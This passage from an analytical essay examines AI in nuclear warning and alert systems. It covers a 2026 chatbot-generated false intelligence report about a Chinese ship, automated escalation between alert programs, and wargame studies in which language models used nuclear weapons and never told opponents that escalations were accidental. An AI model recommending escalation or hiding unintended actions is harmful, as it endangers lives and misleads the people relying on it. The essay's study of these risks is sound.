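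The crisis figures come from counting alarms over a million hypothetical occasions like the one in the second row. An attack occurs on 1,000 of them, and the system detects 990. On the other 999,000 it gives about 100 false alarms, so 990 of roughly 1,090 alarms, or 91 percent, are real. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, there are about 1,000 false alarms and only about half of all alarms are real. Operators who relied on the system's peacetime performance would still believe that 91 percent were real.

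One reason to expect such a rise is that in October 1962, a change meant to improve warning during the crisis helped cause the false alarm at Moorestown. Software that calculates its confidence scores from peacetime data could make the same mistake as the operators in the example and report the result with unwarranted precision.

This is why a second sensor is valuable. In the last row of the table, an alarm from another sensor with the same error rates would raise the chance of a real attack from 50 percent to 99.9 percent, and silence would lower it to about 1 percent. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently. If one program processes both feeds, a fault in it can look like two sensors agreeing. DIU's request that outputs show where their data came from is therefore important, but an operator would need time to read that information and enough knowledge to doubt it.

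### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The clearest recent case comes from ordinary military intelligence, not nuclear warning. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

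ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a detailed summary of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. The analyst then circulated it.

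Commanders believed the report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

In 2026, as with the radiation reading from the Soviet freighter in 1973, a mistaken identification of a ship's cargo contributed to a military decision. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the 2026 report "almost started a war." That may be too strong, since nobody boarded the ship, and a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic quarrel. The report's standard format also hid the weakness of the evidence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that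 the format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

The chatbot's answer may have looked well supported because two different sources had gone into it. However, combining sources does not check one against the other, and the analyst apparently did not check them. The reviewers did, and their work is the best evidence here for keeping people involved. But they began only just before the boarding, and a missile warning would leave much less time.

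The problem may extend beyond one analyst. CNN's sources described similar earlier errors, and Schuler reports that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators demanded investigations. Oversight inside the Pentagon was limited. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

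### Software that sets readiness

So far the software has only informed people, who then gave the orders. We can only infer from the historical cases what would happen to Sagan's mechanism if software also changed the level of readiness, since none of them involved such a system.

Software would prevent some of these problems. Officers carried out Nixon's 1969 orders selectively, whereas a program would send every unit the same instructions and could record which ones had complied. It might also have flagged the 1962 missile test at Vandenberg by comparing scheduled launches with the new alert order, but only if someone had thought of that conflict beforehand.

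In other respects software would make matters worse. Someone has to decide before the crisis, perhaps years before, which conditions justify which steps, without knowing what the crisis will be about. The Czar had this problem with his mobilization plans in 1914. A program could offer more options than a railroad timetable, but only those its designers had prepared. Leaders might also be less aware of what they had set in motion. Kissinger took part in the meeting that ordered the 1973 alert, but learned its details from the radio. A president who approved a set of software rules on taking office would know even less about the particular actions that followed.

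Uniform execution also removes useful disobedience. At Volk Field an officer drove in front of moving aircraft because he realized the alarm was wrong. But people do not always use this freedom. On June 6, 1980, SAC's duty officers reacted to a false display much as a simple program would have, even though the same fault had fooled them three days earlier. Better software might have taken the earlier fault into account, but it would then have needed a rule for when to start trusting the display again, which is hard to set in advance.

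The Soviet Union considered a more extreme version in the 1980s. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, officials discussed a mode in which a reserve command post would automatically issue a launch order once it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. They would have activated this mode in a "threatening period" and told the adversary about it. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way.

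Under the ordinary Soviet procedure, by contrast, the system could not physically transmit a launch order in peacetime until the top political and military leaders had sent a preliminary command. This made one important change in readiness a political decision, separate from the decision to fire. It is a useful model for an automated alert posture, because software could prepare many lesser steps and still be unable to take that one. But the General Staff could probably raise readiness in other ways before the command, so the arrangement did not put every alert measure under political control.

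### Do the human-control pledges cover alerts?

The main international pledges are about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that, in Shanahan's summary, AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. In a 2022 paper that does not mention AI, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment." A draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained almost the same words, but the published version left out nuclear weapons.

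"Employment" means use, so none of these texts plainly covers a change in alert level. The 2022 promise comes closest, because a warning that leads to a launch decision surely informs it. A government could argue that moving bombers to higher readiness also informs or prepares such a decision, or just as easily that an alert is only a precaution, which the promise doesn't cover. A program that raised readiness but left the launch decision to the president would probably comply with the Biden–Xi agreement.

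Shanahan wants leaders to affirm human control over all aspects of nuclear weapon "deployment and employment." The word "deployment" would cover at least some alert measures, but a clearer pledge would name changes in readiness and specify who must approve them. Even such a pledge would not have prevented the alarm of June 1980, when people approved every step. Requiring approval does more good if the person approving has independent evidence, enough time and permission to do nothing.

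### The case for AI, and for reviewing it

The strongest argument for using AI in warning is that it could save time. For their model of accidental nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues estimated that American leaders deciding whether to launch on warning would most likely have about 20 minutes if the missiles came from land, but only about 3 if they came from submarines. Their central estimate for resolving a routine false alarm was three and a half minutes. In the submarine case, an ordinary check could therefore use up all the time leaders have to decide, and software that did it in ten seconds would leave them most of that time.

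Agahi adds that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and detect unusual patterns in a failing sensor's readings. Either would reduce false alarms, and in the example above, reducing them matters as much as anything the operators do. A program that continually compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data would probably have found the bad chip at once.

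On June 3, 1980, NORAD had the right answer within about three minutes, but officers kept following the checklist and the alert lasted another half hour. Faster analysis would not have helped them. Leaders might not get any time that AI did save, because commanders could use it to act sooner. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress.

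In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues for fail-safe reviews, in which independent reviewers regularly examine a country's nuclear forces and supporting systems for anything that could lead to a weapon's use by accident, through misjudgment or without authority. She argues that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient if that person relies on AI-generated assessments or has to work at a pace AI sets. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she thinks those assumptions may no longer hold with AI.

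Sagan's finding that military organizations have reasons to hide near misses supports the requirement of independence, since these organizations should not be the only judges of their own warning software. Reviewers would also have to look beyond NC3. The analyst in 2026 worked outside the nuclear chain of command, and Shanahan had warned in 2025 that generative AI used outside that chain could still shape nuclear decisions. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would take little effort, and someone might have checked the report about the Chinese ship sooner if it had carried a similar label.

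Periodic reviews miss software changes made between them. DIU wants its program to update its models of weapons performance continuously, so reviewers could approve a version that is replaced within a month. They would need to repeat the important tests after each major change, including tests under crisis conditions, with unfamiliar movements, missing sensors and sleep-deprived operators.

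## Could automated forces escalate before leaders can intervene?

A government can test its own alert software but not how it will interact with an opponent's. Together, the two programs could greatly speed up Bracken's "mutually reinforcing alert," in which each side's precautions prompt the other's.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, States A and B both start at level 5 of a DEFCON-style scale, the lowest level of readiness. A raises its readiness one level, to 4. Each side then responds by going one level beyond the other's last move.

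| Move | Side | New level | Time since first move, if a response takes six hours | Time since first move, if a response takes two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| 3 | A | 2 | 12 hours | 4 minutes |
| 4 | B | 1 | 18 hours | 6 minutes |

Leaders can meet, check the intelligence and telephone each other in eighteen hours, but six minutes is too short for them to confer. In 1973, the officials in the Situation Room took about an hour to agree on a single change of alert level. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show an earlier disagreement about whether even fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack would be enough. Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that it would allow time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and send out the order. A National Security Council study from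 the same period concluded that fifteen minutes was hardly enough.

The rule for responding matters as much as the speed. If B only matches A's new level, the exchange ends at level 4. If neither program may go past level 3 without a leader's order, it ends after the second move. A single refusal also ends the exchange. Reaching level 1 takes three responses after the first move, so if each happens with probability *q*, the chance of reaching it is *q*³. Two programs that always follow the rule would reach level 1 every time, while officers who respond nine times out of ten would reach it 73 percent of the time, and officers who respond half the time would reach it one time in eight.

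Physical work slows some escalation, because crews need hours to load bombers and submarines need hours to move, however quickly the order arrives. Speed matters most for orders, air defense, cyber operations and missile launches. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch them. Commanders cannot recall missiles after launch, as they can bombers on the way to their targets.

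However, an opponent may react to an order before any aircraft moves, because intelligence agencies intercept military communications. Two programs that treated intercepted orders as completed steps could send each other to level 1 in six minutes, while most bombers on both sides were still unloaded. Leaders would then have some hours to cancel the orders, but each would have to do so while believing the other was preparing for war.

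### The general who did not respond

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021), American signals intelligence showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In the terms of the example, the exercise was the first move and the Soviet alert was the second. The third would have been to raise American readiness in response, but Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the U.S. Air Forces in Europe and later director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, chose not to.

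Perroots remained uneasy about it. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he wrote to senior intelligence officials asking what might have happened if American forces had begun "a precautionary generation of forces." His letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger," and commended him for avoiding escalation.

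Historians dispute how dangerous the episode was, and some doubt that Soviet leaders seriously expected an attack. Perroots's choice looks right on either view, because a matching alert would have seemed to confirm the Soviets' fears if they were frightened and would have been unnecessary if they were only taking precautions. An automated system could also have held back if its designers had programmed it to discount Soviet alerts during NATO exercises, but they would have had to foresee that an exercise could cause one. Nor is it wise to count on every officer to act as Perroots did. In June 1980, SAC's duty officers sent crews to their aircraft twice in one week.

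### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they have used AI models to play the leaders in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

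On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, without seeing the opponent's choice. The thirty possible actions were ranked on a scale from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). A return to the starting positions was at 0, all-out conventional war was at 100, nuclear alerts and similar signals began at 125, and limited nuclear use was at 450. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

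Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. The tactical use figure may be too high, because he counts every action from 450 upward on the ladder as use, and two of those actions are only threats. The models never chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

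Nine of the games had no announced deadline. The other twelve ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and whoever held more territory then won. This changed the results dramatically, as the models' wins and losses against one another show:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 held back and lost when there was no deadline. Its highest action in a game was typically 175, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, compared with 900 when there was a deadline. On the last turn of one game it was losing, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Testing the model only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

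Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models read that defeat would destroy their government. In another, they read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in that scenario Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn. The scoring also favored aggression, because the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions.

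#### Accidents in the simulation

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher, depending on how great a risk of miscalculation the model had reported. Only the side that had the accident learned that the change was accidental.

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated its chosen action. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning (950), and the simulation moved it up one rung. In the other it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets," and the simulation moved it up three rungs. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in these games, but in his main text he attributes both outcomes to accidents.

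Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions invited the models to consider it, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This is close to Sagan's fear that an action would go further than the leader ordered and the other side would take it for policy. But Payne set the accident rate himself and allowed accidents only to make things worse, so his games show how these models behaved after accidents but can't be used to estimate how often real forces would have them.

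The risk of an accident grows with the number of actions each side takes. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 percent chance of going wrong and two sides take ten such actions each, the chance of at least one accident is about 88 percent. Real rates are presumably far lower, but software that makes more moves in an hour still raises the chance of an accident in that hour.

### Asking the same question five times

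Payne's 21 games are too few to separate a model's habits from chance. In August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models simple questions many times in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

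In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

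The models' answers also varied between runs, which a commander who asked only once would have no way of knowing. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and appeared far less prone to escalate in the benchmark. The added sentences about survival and a strategic strike raised its share of nuclear answers by only 4.2 percentage points. The benchmark had no opponent, score or deadline, and any of these differences could explain the result. Its fixed list of answers also left out some sensible ones. When the researchers repeated some escalation questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

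This line of research is recent. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have since superseded every model in Payne's tournament, as well as the GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro versions in the benchmark, so the scores are out of date. Varying the deadline and asking more than once are just as useful for testing newer models.

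The conditions in these studies are far from those of a real command system. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He expects models to advise people instead. According to Wolfe (2026) in *Playing the Adversary*, a test of an AI opponent in a NATO wargame, most military interest is also in this advisory role. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues studied what human leaders do with a model's advice. They also did not compare the models with people facing the same scenarios, so we cannot tell whether human players would have been more restrained. An automated alert posture might not use a language model at all. A short list of fixed rules could produce the exchange in the worked example, and engineers could test those rules directly.

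The games in which a model played against its own copy suggest that such tests should include both sides. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. In both games the players rated each other's threats as highly credible, so credibility alone did not determine whether a crisis was stable.

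### Would automation make threats more effective?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that some leaders may be tempted to give up control. Automation offers another answer to Schelling's problem of how to make a suicidal threat believable, because a computer has no reason to hold back unless its programmers supply one. A leader who hands the decision to a machine is therefore like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a country could seize territory and then use such a machine to threaten anyone who tries to take it back.

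*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's research, cites Sagan's 1985 article for the idea that putting nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert can make threats more credible. This citation is one of the few direct links in print between the article and automation. Automation takes the idea further, since a person must still decide to fire when forces are on hair-trigger alert.

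In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the argument in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat relative to the one Putin controlled.

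| | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

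The results for members of Parliament matter most because members are closest to the decision. Puzzlingly, they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Each member also read both versions, which may have encouraged some to answer them differently. There is some evidence that automation makes threats more effective, but it is uneven and comes from a single scenario.

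The first survey also points to a problem with such threats, which work by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin, but it raised the perceived chance of an accident by about 13 points even if NATO complied. The extra danger of defying him hardly changed. People may still back down because the situation frightens them more, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. But a government that expects an accident either way has less to gain by complying and more reason to try to disable the automated system.

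Sagan's dilemma is sharpest here, because what makes the threat credible also prevents the leader from withdrawing it. Suppose NATO privately agreed to stay out of Estonia, but one of its exercises looked to Russian sensors like a deployment of strike aircraft. Putin would want to stop the launch, but a system that let him do so would have been a less convincing threat. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that the computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. The automated threat remained more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant. This only hints that a possible override weakens the threat's effect, because the experiment did not compare the two wordings directly.

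Governments have looked for a middle course before. President Reagan signed a directive, now in the National Security Archive collection, under which the United States would not rely on launching its missiles on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. This kept some of the deterrent value of launch on warning and left the decision with the president, but it didn't give him more time to decide.

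The experiments did not test automated alerts, which might seem to offer another compromise because they would raise the danger without firing anything. Participants could also only choose whether to support defying the threat, whereas a real government could respond by raising its own alert level. If its software raised the level automatically, the leader who made the threat would face the six-minute exchange in the worked example.
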